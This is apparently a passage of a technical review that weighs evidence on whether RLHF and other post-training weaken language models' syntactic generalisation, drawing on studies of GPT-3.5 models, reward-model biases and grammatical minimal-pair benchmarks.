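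The prompt also affected accuracy more than the choice between these two models did. One prompt, meant to draw attention to grammar, used examples that showed the model how to name the subject, object and verb before answering. With this prompt, accuracy on pairs without an implication fell from 91% to 57% for text-davinci-002 and from 70% to 48% for text-davinci-003, which narrowed the gap between the models from 21 points to 9.

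### The conjecture and its premises

Mueller and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may match a model's language to human judgements of quality in meaning, while causing it to "assign lower importance to structural features". Supervised fine-tuning on human feedback, they add, may match those judgements less well but preserve sensitivity to syntax better. This amounts to four claims:

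1. Human judgements reward what an answer means and how good it seems, much more than they reward sensitivity to sentence structure.
2. Reinforcement learning on these judgements makes the model give less weight to structure.
3. This loss of weight caused text-davinci-003's worse generalisation.
4. A model that learns from human feedback through supervised fine-tuning keeps more of its sensitivity to syntax.

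The experiment is mainly relevant to the last two claims. It didn't test the claim about human judgements, and it observed only finished models, not how reinforcement learning had changed them.

Elsewhere in the paper, Mueller and colleagues suggest instead that RLHF improves features unrelated to linguistic reasoning. Under this explanation, the model's sensitivity to syntax could decay because training changes the weights for other reasons and does nothing to protect it, not because meaning displaces syntax.

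The two versions make different predictions. In "The book read the student", the syntax makes the book the reader, but the meanings of the words suggest it is the student. If meaning displaces syntax, a model should name the student as the reader more often after preference training, and it should do better on sentences where the meanings of the words point to the right answer. If syntax merely decays, the model's mistakes needn't follow the meanings of the words. The transformation tasks and HANS can't distinguish the two versions, because the words they use give no such clues.

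### Can RLHF explain the difference between the models?

Attributing the difference to RLHF assumes that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were otherwise alike. OpenAI hasn't published enough to check this. Mueller and colleagues had to estimate how much text the models had trained on, and they list both models' parameter counts as unknown. A difference in how much code the models trained on could alone matter, because the study's main finding is that training on code improves generalisation.

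The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings, because both models were trained with them. Text-davinci-002 learned to imitate outputs that people had rated highly. If people's ratings favour meaning over structure, that preference influenced the choice of its training data too. The experiment is therefore closer to a comparison of two ways of using ratings, with unknown differences in the ratings, the prompts and the amount of training.

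GPT-4 is a counterexample to the idea that RLHF always leads to poor syntactic generalisation. OpenAI trained it with RLHF, yet Mueller and colleagues found that it and code-davinci-002 were the best at the transformation tasks. GPT-4 could have done better before RLHF, but not by much with the code prompt, where it scored 97%. Its performance is weaker evidence about RLHF's effect on text-davinci-003, because a more capable model could lose a similar amount of ability and still score well.

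Mueller and colleagues call text-davinci-003 the only GPT-3.5 model trained with RLHF, but they also write that GPT-3.5 Turbo builds on it. Turbo failed to learn the transformation tasks even on familiar sentences, so it does not provide a second test.

The evidence that supervised fine-tuning preserves syntax is no stronger. Google made Flan-PaLM by instruction-tuning PaLM, and on HANS pairs where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, it scored 39%, compared with 60% for PaLM. This 21-point drop is as large as the gap between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and it occurred without RLHF. The comparison is also better controlled, because Flan-PaLM's base model is known. Flan-PaLM was trained on demonstrations rather than highly rated outputs, so its result doesn't refute the exact claim about feedback, but it shows that supervised training can lower a model's HANS score this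 much.

Other work suggests checking the training data before attributing the difference to the training method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks when the training data had varied prompts and worked-out reasoning. Supervised models trained on unchanging prompts had seemed only to memorise. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, supervised fine-tuning generalises to new problems if its data cover the methods those problems require. Neither result is about syntax, but if text-davinci-002's demonstrations included more rewriting or grammar exercises than text-davinci-003's training prompts, that could explain the difference without any special effect of reinforcement learning.

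Sample size is a smaller problem. When two models are each tested on 100 sentences and score around 80%, a gap of up to about 11 points could easily be due to chance, assuming their answers are independent. Text-davinci-003 consistently did worse, which makes chance less likely. Mueller and colleagues argue that 100 sentences are enough because the grammar produces so few structures and the sentences differ mainly in their words. That supports the estimate for these structures, but it also means the result covers only a narrow part of English syntax.

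Mueller and colleagues call the finding preliminary and ask for experiments that add and remove RLHF in models of several designs and sizes. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), two of whom worked on the original study, later list it among "observational" studies of code training, which compare models that have already been trained. The conjecture about RLHF is based on the same kind of comparison, but with fewer models.

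### Would lost calibration have the same cause?

Mueller and colleagues note that their result fits with preliminary evidence that RLHF damages other abilities, such as calibration, for which they cite OpenAI's page on GPT-4. They leave open whether there is a causal link. However, the explanations for the two effects involve different parts of training. Calibration can suffer because a model gets more expected reward by putting more probability on the better answer, even when the reward tracks correctness perfectly. The conjecture about syntax depends on what people prefer.

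Sharpening, the most likely reason for much of the lost calibration, can't easily explain the mistakes in question formation. Suppose that on a group of sentences a calibrated model gives "Haven't" a probability of 60% as the first word and "Have" 40%. Raising these probabilities to the power 2.5 and rescaling them gives 73% and 27%. The model is now overconfident, but at temperature 0 it still writes "Haven't". Mueller and colleagues scored only the first word, so the score wouldn't change. Sharpening whole replies could change the first word if one option had many possible endings and the other had few, but this is unlikely here because the rest of the question mostly copies the statement.

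A bonus for one kind of answer could cause both effects, because it can change the model's answer as well as its confidence. If training favours affirmative forms and adds 1 to the log-odds of "Have", the model switches to "Have" on these sentences, and its accuracy falls from 60% to 40% while its confidence rises from 60% to 64%.

If such a bonus were the common cause, calibration and sensitivity to syntax should get worse together as preference training goes on, and overconfidence should be greatest on sentences where the favoured form is wrong. A weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model should worsen both. Removing the bonus from the reward should improve both, whereas temperature scaling should improve only calibration.

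If the causes are separate, researchers should be able to produce one effect without the other. For example, they could use an automatic check to reward a model for moving the correct auxiliary in sentences where the two rules give different answers. This should make the model follow the structural rule more often, but it could still become overconfident on sentences where it remains unsure.

GPT-4 gives some reason to doubt a close link between calibration and syntactic sensitivity. OpenAI reported that post-training hurt its calibration significantly, yet it was one of the two best models on the transformation tasks. In their survey, Chaudhari and colleagues say that RLHF models generalise impressively to new prompts but may lose calibration. Generalising to new prompts is not the same as generalising to new sentence structures, which the better evidence on RLHF and generalisation does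 not cover either.

### RLHF and generalisation to new kinds of request

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared versions of LLaMA 7B from before and after reinforcement learning, a comparison that was missing for GPT-3.5. They tested the models on requests similar to the training data and on requests of a different kind. They also tested best-of-16, where the supervised model generates 16 answers and the reward model selects one, leaving the language model's weights unchanged.

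For summarisation, the models were trained on Reddit posts, and the researchers tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, the researchers used existing models from the AlpacaFarm project. The test sets were new instructions of the same type as in training, the more varied AlpacaEval collection, and requests with several steps that often build on each other. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer.

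The RLHF models beat the supervised ones on every test set, familiar or not. This alone doesn't show that they generalised better, because a model that starts ahead can stay ahead even if its performance drops more on unfamiliar inputs. Performance dropped by about the same amount for all the methods when they moved from Reddit posts to news articles. The drops were also similar on AlpacaEval, but RLHF held up much better on the requests with several steps. Kirk and colleagues describe the results as "mixed" once they take account of performance on familiar inputs.

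Reinforcement learning was not consistently worse than best-of-16 either. Best-of-16 did better on both summarisation tests, but RLHF did better on all three instruction-following tests. This is some evidence against a general rule that human feedback does less harm when the reward doesn't change a model's weights, though none of these tests measured syntax.

These results are strong evidence against the broad claim that RLHF makes models worse at handling anything new, but much weaker evidence about syntax. A model can write a good summary of a news article while using the wrong rule for rare sentence structures, since such structures may hardly ever affect which summary reads better. GPT-4's judgements also resemble the human preferences that RLHF optimises, so if sentence structure doesn't affect those preferences, it would have little effect on the test results either.

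Theoretical work has the same limit. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the generalisation error of RLHF that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of training data. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features. The bound applies to how well a model scores on its reward, so it guarantees nothing about sentence structure if the reward doesn't depend on structure.

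### The experiment that would test the conjecture

No published study seems to repeat Mueller and colleagues' tests on an open model before and after its preference training, although one could exist under an unrelated title. Repeating the original comparison exactly would be hard because OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 while the study was under way. The researchers could finish only because Microsoft Azure still offered the model.

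Kirk and colleagues' approach would work with sentences from question formation and tense reinflection, but the supervised starting model should be chosen carefully. The supervised AlpacaFarm model learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, the model whose syntax is in question, so it may already have picked up any weakness by imitation. Using demonstrations written by people would avoid this problem.

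Researchers could take one such checkpoint and train some copies with PPO or DPO and others to imitate the most highly rated answers, using the same prompts and ratings. If they recorded the probability of each possible first word as well as the model's choice, they could measure syntactic generalisation and calibration on the same sentences. They would also need sentences where word meanings suggest the wrong answer. Without these, they could find that a model relies less on structure but not whether it relies more on meaning.

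## What preference rewards select for

The first premise of Mueller and colleagues' conjecture is that people reward meaning much more than sentence structure. In RLHF, a reward model stands in for those people, so we can test the premise by finding out what raises the scores it gives. Researchers have found that much of what raises these scores is neither meaning nor syntax.

### Length and other matters of style

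Length is the best-documented influence. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied it using three sets of preferences: human ratings of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and dialogues in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply (RLCD). For each set, they trained a reward model and used it to train a LLaMA-7B model with PPO.

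To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted the answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the scores before and after PPO within each group. They also ran PPO with the reward model replaced by a formula that gives the highest reward to answers of a chosen length. The last three columns of the table show how often each method's answers beat the supervised model's, as judged by a panel of OpenAI models instead of humans.

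| Preferences | Average tokens, before → after PPO | Reward gain left at equal length | PPO wins | PPO with length-only reward wins | Longest of 8 supervised answers wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than longer answers. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths, but the share was still only 15% in a run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the WebGPT data was balanced so that longer answers were no longer preferred more often, the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, slightly better than guessing, so it seems to have learned mostly about length from the ratings.

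Rewarding length can change more than style, though. On WebGPT, the length-only reward produced answers averaging 118 tokens, which did better than the longest of eight supervised answers, even though those averaged 141. Without the penalty for drift, the length-only reward did worse on all three datasets. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages the model from padding answers with repetition, so it has to lengthen them by describing more. The judges may also favour long answers.

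Newer reward models still have the length bias, and *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between a reward model's preferences and response length. Other biases involve formatting and tone. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length, and *BiasReducer* (2026) adds hedging, meaning cautious language regardless of the answer's quality. Some biases are small. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models and found that this accounted for about 1% of the variation in how they ranked answers, though the figure was 4–16% for individual models.

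Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO and a reward model, and in some runs subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the replies, but the model's stated confidence rose and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell. Without the penalty, neither changed, so RLHF alone didn't make the model overconfident in this experiment. The researchers argue that style features tend to occur together, so a model penalized for one will exploit the others. Part of the effect could simply be that the model dropped caveats to save tokens.

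### Harmlessness, eloquence and tone

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) studied features of content as well as style. They compared two small open reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One was trained on three datasets about the quality of answers and summaries, and the other on the same datasets plus Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to the reward score, holding the prompt and the other features fixed.

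Before training on the Anthropic data, the reward model scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones. After training, it scored them 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. Scores spanned 14 to 15 points both before and after training, so a narrower scale can't explain the smaller bonus.

This looks like a shift from form to content, as the conjecture would predict. But eloquence is a loose label for good expression, and a clumsy sentence can be grammatical. The added comparisons were also partly about harm, so harmlessness unsurprisingly gained weight. Comparisons about style might have had the opposite effect.

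Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1% of the preference pairs in a different tone, and used a text-similarity model to check that the meaning stayed close to the original. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only positivity had a significant effect. The odds that the reward model stopped agreeing with the human choice rose by 13% when the preferred text became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected text became more positive.

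### Same meaning, different score

A reward model's choices can change when the wording of the answers changes but their meaning doesn't. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering the pairs in RewardBench, usually changing both answers in the same way so that the better one should still win. When Llama 3 70B paraphrased the pairs, the accuracy of a conventionally trained reward model fell by about 5 points on ordinary chat, 7 on harder chat, 5 on reasoning and 12 on safety.

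Layout could affect a reward model's scores more than wording. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the right solution always has its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The model still ranked many right solutions above wrong ones, but some of its original accuracy had depended on the box.

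Wu and colleagues reduced this brittleness by training a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. On ordinary chat, the average loss across all their alterations fell from 15.3 points to 7.9, but on reasoning, the loss from paraphrasing didn't shrink. Similarly, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that rewording an instruction could reverse vision-language models' judgments of whether a task had succeeded, and that models trained to give rewards were much more consistent.

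These results are evidence against the idea that reward models respond only to meaning, not form. They are less informative about syntax, because the paraphrases also change the words, and Wu and colleagues can't guarantee that the meaning stays exactly the same.

### Does rewarding meaning work against syntax?

Even a reward based purely on meaning needn't make a model less sensitive to syntactic structure. If a user writes, "The judge was paid by the actor. Who received the money?", a rater who notices a wrong answer will reject it, so rewarding the right meaning also rewards the right analysis of the sentence. The conjecture requires a reward that favours answers based on word associations even when the sentence's structure contradicts them.

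More often, structure will make no difference to the reward, because both answers are fluent and the rater chooses between them for other reasons. Suppose the starting model gives the grammatical version of an answer 99 times the probability of an ungrammatical version. By the formula for the penalised optimum, the ratio should stay at 99 to 1 if both versions get the same score. If the ungrammatical version scores 0.1 points lower and $\beta$ is 0.05, the ratio rises to about 730 to 1. The ratio falls only if the ungrammatical version scores higher, perhaps because it's longer. A lead of 0.1 points would reduce it to about 13 to 1.

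A reward that ignores syntactic structure therefore doesn't push a model to stop using it. Real training can miss the optimum and disturb abilities that the reward doesn't measure, but that would be the decay described earlier, not a shift from relying on structure to relying on meaning.

Researchers could test a reward model for displacement directly by giving it a short passage and two answers that differ only in who did what to whom. The usual associations between the words would suggest the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half. A reward model that did much worse on the second half would be passing on the kind of preference the conjecture requires.

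### Which words change after tuning

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared Llama 2 7B Chat with its base model. They had the chat model answer 1,000 requests, always using its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the reply so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

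The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, including greetings, thanks, linking words such as "However", and the beginnings of refusals and safety warnings. Words that carried an answer's facts usually matched the base model's first choice. The differences shrank as a reply went on.

Lin and colleagues found similarly few shifts in two other pairs of models, Llama 2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. But Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning, and Llama 2 Chat had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so none of the three comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF.

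The method also makes the models look more alike than they are when each writes alone, because the base model is continuing a reply that the chat model has already begun in an assistant's style, such as "Thank you for asking! The". A token counts as unchanged if it remains the most likely, even if its probability rises from 40% to 95%, so a model could become severely overconfident without changing the 77.7% figure.

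A loss of syntactic sensitivity could also be hard to see in these figures. In question formation, a model goes wrong by choosing "Has" instead of "Hasn't" as the first word. That would change one token in a twelve-token question, or 8%, and the token wouldn't count as shifted if "Has" had been the base model's second choice. The study is good evidence that tuning mostly changes style in ordinary replies, but it didn't test sentences where structure decides the answer.

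### What reinforcement learning strengthened in a mathematics model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for changes inside a model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the dictionary's features correspond to something recognisable, such as a line break. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, saved 13 checkpoints, and fitted one dictionary of 12,288 features to all the checkpoints so that they could follow the same feature through training.

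Most of the change involved about ten features. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that grew weaker responded to the things and units in the problem and to connecting text.

This was reinforcement learning with an automatic check, not preference training. The model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and written in a particular format. The table shows how much of the improvement came from the format.

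| Model | Right answer in the wrapper | Right answer in any format | Wrapper present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before training, with the strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

For the last row, Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the original model's hidden states without retraining it. This reproduced training's effect on format, which suggests that the features caused that effect. Accuracy regardless of format hardly changed after the short run, but it rose from 30.0% to 40.8% in a run with 2,000 further steps.

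The stronger formatting features and weaker content features don't establish that training favoured form over meaning, which would be the opposite of the conjecture. Formatting isn't syntax, and the model's accuracy didn't fall, so the weaker content features don't show that it understood problems less well. The researchers also measured the features at the last token of the prompt, where a change may reflect how the model is about to begin its reply. They found the same formatting pattern in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their tests of what caused the models' behaviour were inconclusive at those sizes.

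### Training the same small model with different rewards

*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) varied the kind of reward given to very small models and measured the effect on grammar, which none of the studies above did. The paper is about how children learn grammar. Parents rarely correct grammar explicitly, but a child might still learn from their ordinary reactions which sentences work.

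The researchers first trained models to predict the next word in what caregivers say to children, using 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words of recorded speech. They then scored the caregivers' replies in real conversations for four kinds of feedback:

- *Structural alignment* is how far the caregiver reuses the child's pattern of word classes. If a child says "I eat" and the caregiver replies "You sleep now", the caregiver has reused one pair, pronoun and verb, and added another, verb and adverb, for a score of one half.
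- *Semantic contingency* is how close the reply is in meaning to what the child said, according to a sentence-similarity model.
- *Affective feedback* is how warm or approving the reply is.
- *Communicative feedback* counts an acknowledgement such as "okay" in the child's favour and a request for clarification such as "huh?" against it.

For each kind of feedback, a reward model learned to predict the feedback from the child's words alone. The language models then produced utterances and learned from the reward model's scores through PPO. Afterwards, a classifier built for conversations with children judged whether up to 10,000 utterances per run were grammatical. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the probability of a grammatical utterance, after controlling for length and made-up words.

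| Reward | After pretraining on 1 million words | After pretraining on 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Communicative feedback | +3.3 | +2.4 |
| Affective feedback | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | −9.2 | −6.1 |

All the changes were statistically significant at the 5% level except the 2.4-point change for communicative feedback. When the researchers trained separately on the two parts of communicative feedback, clarification requests helped significantly (by 5.0 and 3.1 points) but acknowledgements didn't. Results from the models pretrained on only 100,000 words were too noisy to include.

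Rewarding structure made the models more grammatical, and rewarding closeness in meaning made them less so. Liu and colleagues suggest that the second effect arises because caregivers often repeat a child's faulty sentence in corrected form. If a child says "he a lion", the caregiver may answer "Yes, he's a lion", which is very close in meaning. Utterances with errors can therefore earn a high score for semantic contingency, and the model learns to make them. People who compare an assistant's replies don't reward errors in this way, so what looks like the best support so far for the conjecture may be weaker than it seems.

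The models trained for semantic contingency also used more content words. This suggests another way the training could produce sentences like "he a lion", which keeps the words that carry the topic and drops only a grammatical one. That would be a version of meaning displacing syntax in what a model writes, whereas Mueller and colleagues' conjecture is about how a model handles the structure of the sentences it is given.

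The minimal-pair tests are closer to that question. None of the four rewards reliably improved scores on BLiMP or on Zorro, a similar test with child-appropriate vocabulary, and the researchers don't single out semantic contingency as lowering them. A reward that directly targeted grammatical errors did raise the scores, so the tests can detect a reward's effect. However, its reward model had learned from BLiMP and Zorro sentences, so part of that gain may be specific to the tests. The four rewards changed how often the models produced grammatical utterances, which needn't mean that the models had learned or lost any general rule.

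### How far the small models can speak for large ones

The models in this experiment had two layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of at most 5,000 words, which gives roughly 9 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than LLaMA-7B. They all shared one design. Liu and colleagues present them as a way to study language learning and do not claim that the results carry over to other models.

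Model size matters because a reward can only reinforce outputs that a model already produces. If a small model omits a necessary verb 30% of the time, a reward that doubles the odds of this error raises the rate to 46%. If a large model makes the same error 0.1% of the time, the same doubling raises the rate to only 0.2%. The losses in the table therefore probably overstate how much a similar reward would harm a large model's everyday grammar.

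A reward could do more harm with rare structures. The models Mueller and colleagues tested often got sentences like the one about the zebras wrong, so a reward that happened to favour the wrong form could have made those mistakes noticeably more common. The caregiver experiment shows that a reward can favour errors without anyone intending it, but that happened because of a habit of parents, and no one has yet found an equivalent habit among the people who rate assistants.

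## Grammatical knowledge in base and tuned models

In the caregiver experiment, rewards changed how often small models wrote grammatical sentences but had no reliable effect on their minimal-pair scores. Several groups have run minimal-pair tests on much larger models, both base and tuned. The tuned models usually score somewhat lower than the base models when researchers compare sentence probabilities, but the gap often shrinks or reverses when researchers ask the models about grammar instead.

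### English minimal pairs

In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024) tested base and tuned models on BLiMP with several methods. One was the usual comparison of total sentence probabilities. Another asked the model separately whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable, then compared the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". A model passes if this relative probability is higher for the grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical one, so a general bias toward "Yes" doesn't mask its preference.

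In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) used both methods on three new versions of the BLiMP sets, which they generated with common, rare and very rare words. Their figures in the table are averages over all three.

| Model | Test | Sentence probability, base → tuned | Yes/No question, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | BLiMP | 79.6% → 77.1% | 73.6% → 88.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | BLiMP | 82.5% → 82.3% | 84.1% → 84.0% |
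| Qwen2 57B | BLiMP | 80.4% → 79.7% | 89.0% → 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | FreqBLiMP | 75.3% → 76.4% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | FreqBLiMP | 76.6% → 75.2% | 85.9% → 87.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | FreqBLiMP | 77.4% → 58.9% | 81.1% → 88.3% |

The tuned models in the first three rows went through both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so their differences from the base models combine the effects of the two. The other rows also compare a base model with a finished release.

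White and Arase write that tuning "consistently" lowers accuracy measured by sentence probability, but Llama 3.1 improved by 1.1 points. Gemma 4 fell the most. Its tuned version did little better than guessing by this measure, yet it got 88.3% on the same sentences when asked about them, so tuning can't have erased its knowledge of grammar. White and Arase suggest that the probability a tuned model gives to a bare sentence may reflect what the model has learned about dialogue format.

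That explanation doesn't account for every loss. Qwen2 did worse by both methods on BLiMP. On CLiMP, a similar test in Chinese, its accuracy on the questions fell from 87.2% to 83.9%, while its accuracy by sentence probability stayed at 85.4%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 also did worse by both methods, falling from 77.9% to 73.9% by sentence probability and from 81.7% to 78.7% on the questions. Some tuned models may therefore have lost a little grammatical knowledge, or become slightly worse at expressing it by either method.

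White and Arase's rare words also help test whether tuned models rely more on familiar word associations than base models do. In the version with very rare words, 86% of the closely linked word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never occur in a large corpus of American English, compared with 18% in the version with common words. If tuning increased this reliance, rare words should hurt the tuned models' performance more than the base models'.

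On the Yes/No questions, tuning did not increase the drop in score from common to very rare words. The drop was 4.5 points for Llama 3.1 both before and after tuning. It shrank from 1.6 to 1.2 points for Qwen2.5 and from 1.6 to 1.4 for Gemma 4. This is modest evidence against the idea that meaning displaces syntax. The evidence would be stronger if the familiar associations had pointed to the wrong answer instead of being absent.

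### Agreement in 101 languages

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) tests whether models recognize when verbs and participles agree with their subjects in number, person and gender. It has about 128,000 minimal pairs in 101 languages, made from sentences in existing grammatical databases. A model needs syntax to find the subject and morphology to identify the right verb form. The table shows three of the models, and its last column gives the change for verbs only.

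| Model | All languages, base → tuned | English, base → tuned | Change in number / person / gender agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 90.2% → 89.3% | 99.0% → 98.3% | −0.9 / −0.9 / −0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90.2% → 85.8% | 98.6% → 96.0% | −4.5 / −4.1 / −5.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 82.7% → 81.5% | 99.5% → 99.1% | −1.6 / −1.1 / −1.1 |

A regression on 42 models estimates that post-training lowers average accuracy by 3.3 points, controlling for model family and size. Within each model in the table, accuracy fell about equally on the three kinds of agreement. English accuracy stayed high, but Gemma 3's error rate in English nearly tripled, from 1.4% to 4.0%.

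Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, ran the test on six model families, including newer ones. Among the largest models in each family, average accuracy fell from 81.9% before post-training to 78.3% after it. The loss ranged from 1.0 point for Qwen 3.5 to 9.5 points for Gemma 4. The comparison covers all of post-training, and they couldn't link the losses to particular stages because the developers haven't documented their procedures.

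Base models were scored on plain text and tuned models inside the chat template, which could account for some of the difference. The format probably doesn't account for much of Gemma 3's loss, though. Gemma 3 lost 4.7 points in this comparison and 4.4 points in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, where trying different chat templates brought no improvement.

When Chen and Jumelet asked the models which of two sentences was grammatical, average accuracy hardly changed, at 70.1% before tuning and 69.6% after. But Llama 3 and TinyAya were close to chance on this question even before tuning, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Of the other four models, three lost between 1 and 3 points and Gemma 3 gained about 1.

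Chen and Jumelet conclude that tuning does the most harm in languages with little text online. The conclusion depends on dividing each loss in accuracy by how far the base model scored above chance. Calculated from the group averages, the languages with the least text lost 18% of their above-chance accuracy, and those with the most lost 7%. In percentage points, accuracy fell least in the languages with the least text, by 2.8 points on average compared with 3.3 to 4.2 in the other groups.

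### What kind of answers the models lost

Chen and Jumelet also tracked individual sentence pairs. Gemma 4 31B got 78.2% of the pairs right both before and after tuning and 4.5% wrong both times. It went from right to wrong on 14.5% and from wrong to right on 2.9%. They describe the changes as strongly one-directional, since losses outnumbered gains five to one.

But the base model had far more right answers than wrong ones before tuning. Tuning reversed about 16% of the right answers and 39% of the wrong ones. The right answers it reversed were mostly on pairs where the base model's preference had been weak. Both results fit a general disturbance of the model's preferences, which would lower a high score without favouring any particular kind of error. This looks more like the decay version of Mueller and colleagues' conjecture than the displacement version.

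Gemma 4 lost 43 English pairs. In one of them, the tuned model preferred "The points system act as a guide to sort out the best candidates". In 37 of the 43, no noun that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb, so most of these errors were unlike the most common error in tense reinflection, where models made the verb agree with the nearest noun. Such nouns may still have made a loss more likely, but judging that requires knowing how many of all the English pairs contain one.

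The conjecture also predicts that tuned models should lose accuracy on syntax while keeping or improving it on semantics. Overall BLiMP scores can't test this because they combine syntax and semantics, and MultiBLiMP has no semantic category. Graichen and colleagues found that only 11 of the 25 papers with BLiMP scores reported them by category.

Researchers could use linguistic probes to compare grammatical knowledge in base and tuned models. Holmes, a large collection of these probes, covers morphology, syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, used a shorter version to study the effects of compressing a model to save memory. Compression did the most harm to discourse, syntax and morphology, so a change to a model can affect these categories unevenly. They tested only base models, so their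 results don't show the effect of tuning. Running the probes on OLMo 2's public checkpoints would show whether syntax declines more than semantics, and at which training stage.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined the circuits, or parts of the network, responsible for subject–verb agreement in five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The circuits for different languages were about as similar to one another after tuning as before. This suggests that tuning doesn't reorganise the circuits, although they could stay equally similar while all working a little less well.

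### Predicting human reading times

People tend to spend longer on words that they don't expect. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal,

$$h(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{the words before it}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives the word. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

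Researchers measure how well a model's surprisals match human reading by fitting two regressions to the time readers spent on each word. The first uses the length and frequency of the word and the two words before it, along with the surprisal of those two earlier words. The second adds the surprisal of the word itself. The model's psychometric predictive power is how much this addition increases the regression's average log-likelihood per word. A higher value means the model's probabilities better predict where readers slow down.

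Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, calculated this for 26 models. They used eye-tracking data from the Dundee Corpus and data from the Natural Stories Corpus, whose participants read word by word at their own pace.

| Base model → tuned model | Tuning | Dundee | Natural Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Included RLHF | 10.33 → 8.97 | 6.41 → 7.07 |
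| Llama 2 13B | Included RLHF | 9.44 → 9.13 | 5.44 → 5.93 |
| Llama 2 70B | Included RLHF | 8.21 → 8.67 | 4.51 → 5.60 |
| Falcon 7B | Supervised | 9.08 → 11.18 | 7.61 → 8.54 |
| Falcon 40B | Supervised | 8.53 → 9.06 | 5.35 → 5.49 |
| GPT-3 → text-davinci-002 | Supervised | 9.93 → 9.35 | 6.45 → 5.30 |
| GPT-3 → text-davinci-003 | Included RLHF | 9.93 → 8.91 | 6.45 → 5.83 |

Predictive power rose in 8 of these 14 comparisons, so tuning had no consistent effect on it. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that RLHF might be more harmful than supervised tuning, because the Falcon models did relatively well. But text-davinci-002 had only supervised tuning and did worse than GPT-3 on both datasets. The comparisons with GPT-3 are also doubtful, because they use davinci-002, which isn't the model that Mueller and colleagues name as text-davinci-002's parent. On Dundee, text-davinci-003 predicted reading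 times worse than text-davinci-002, but it did better on Natural Stories.

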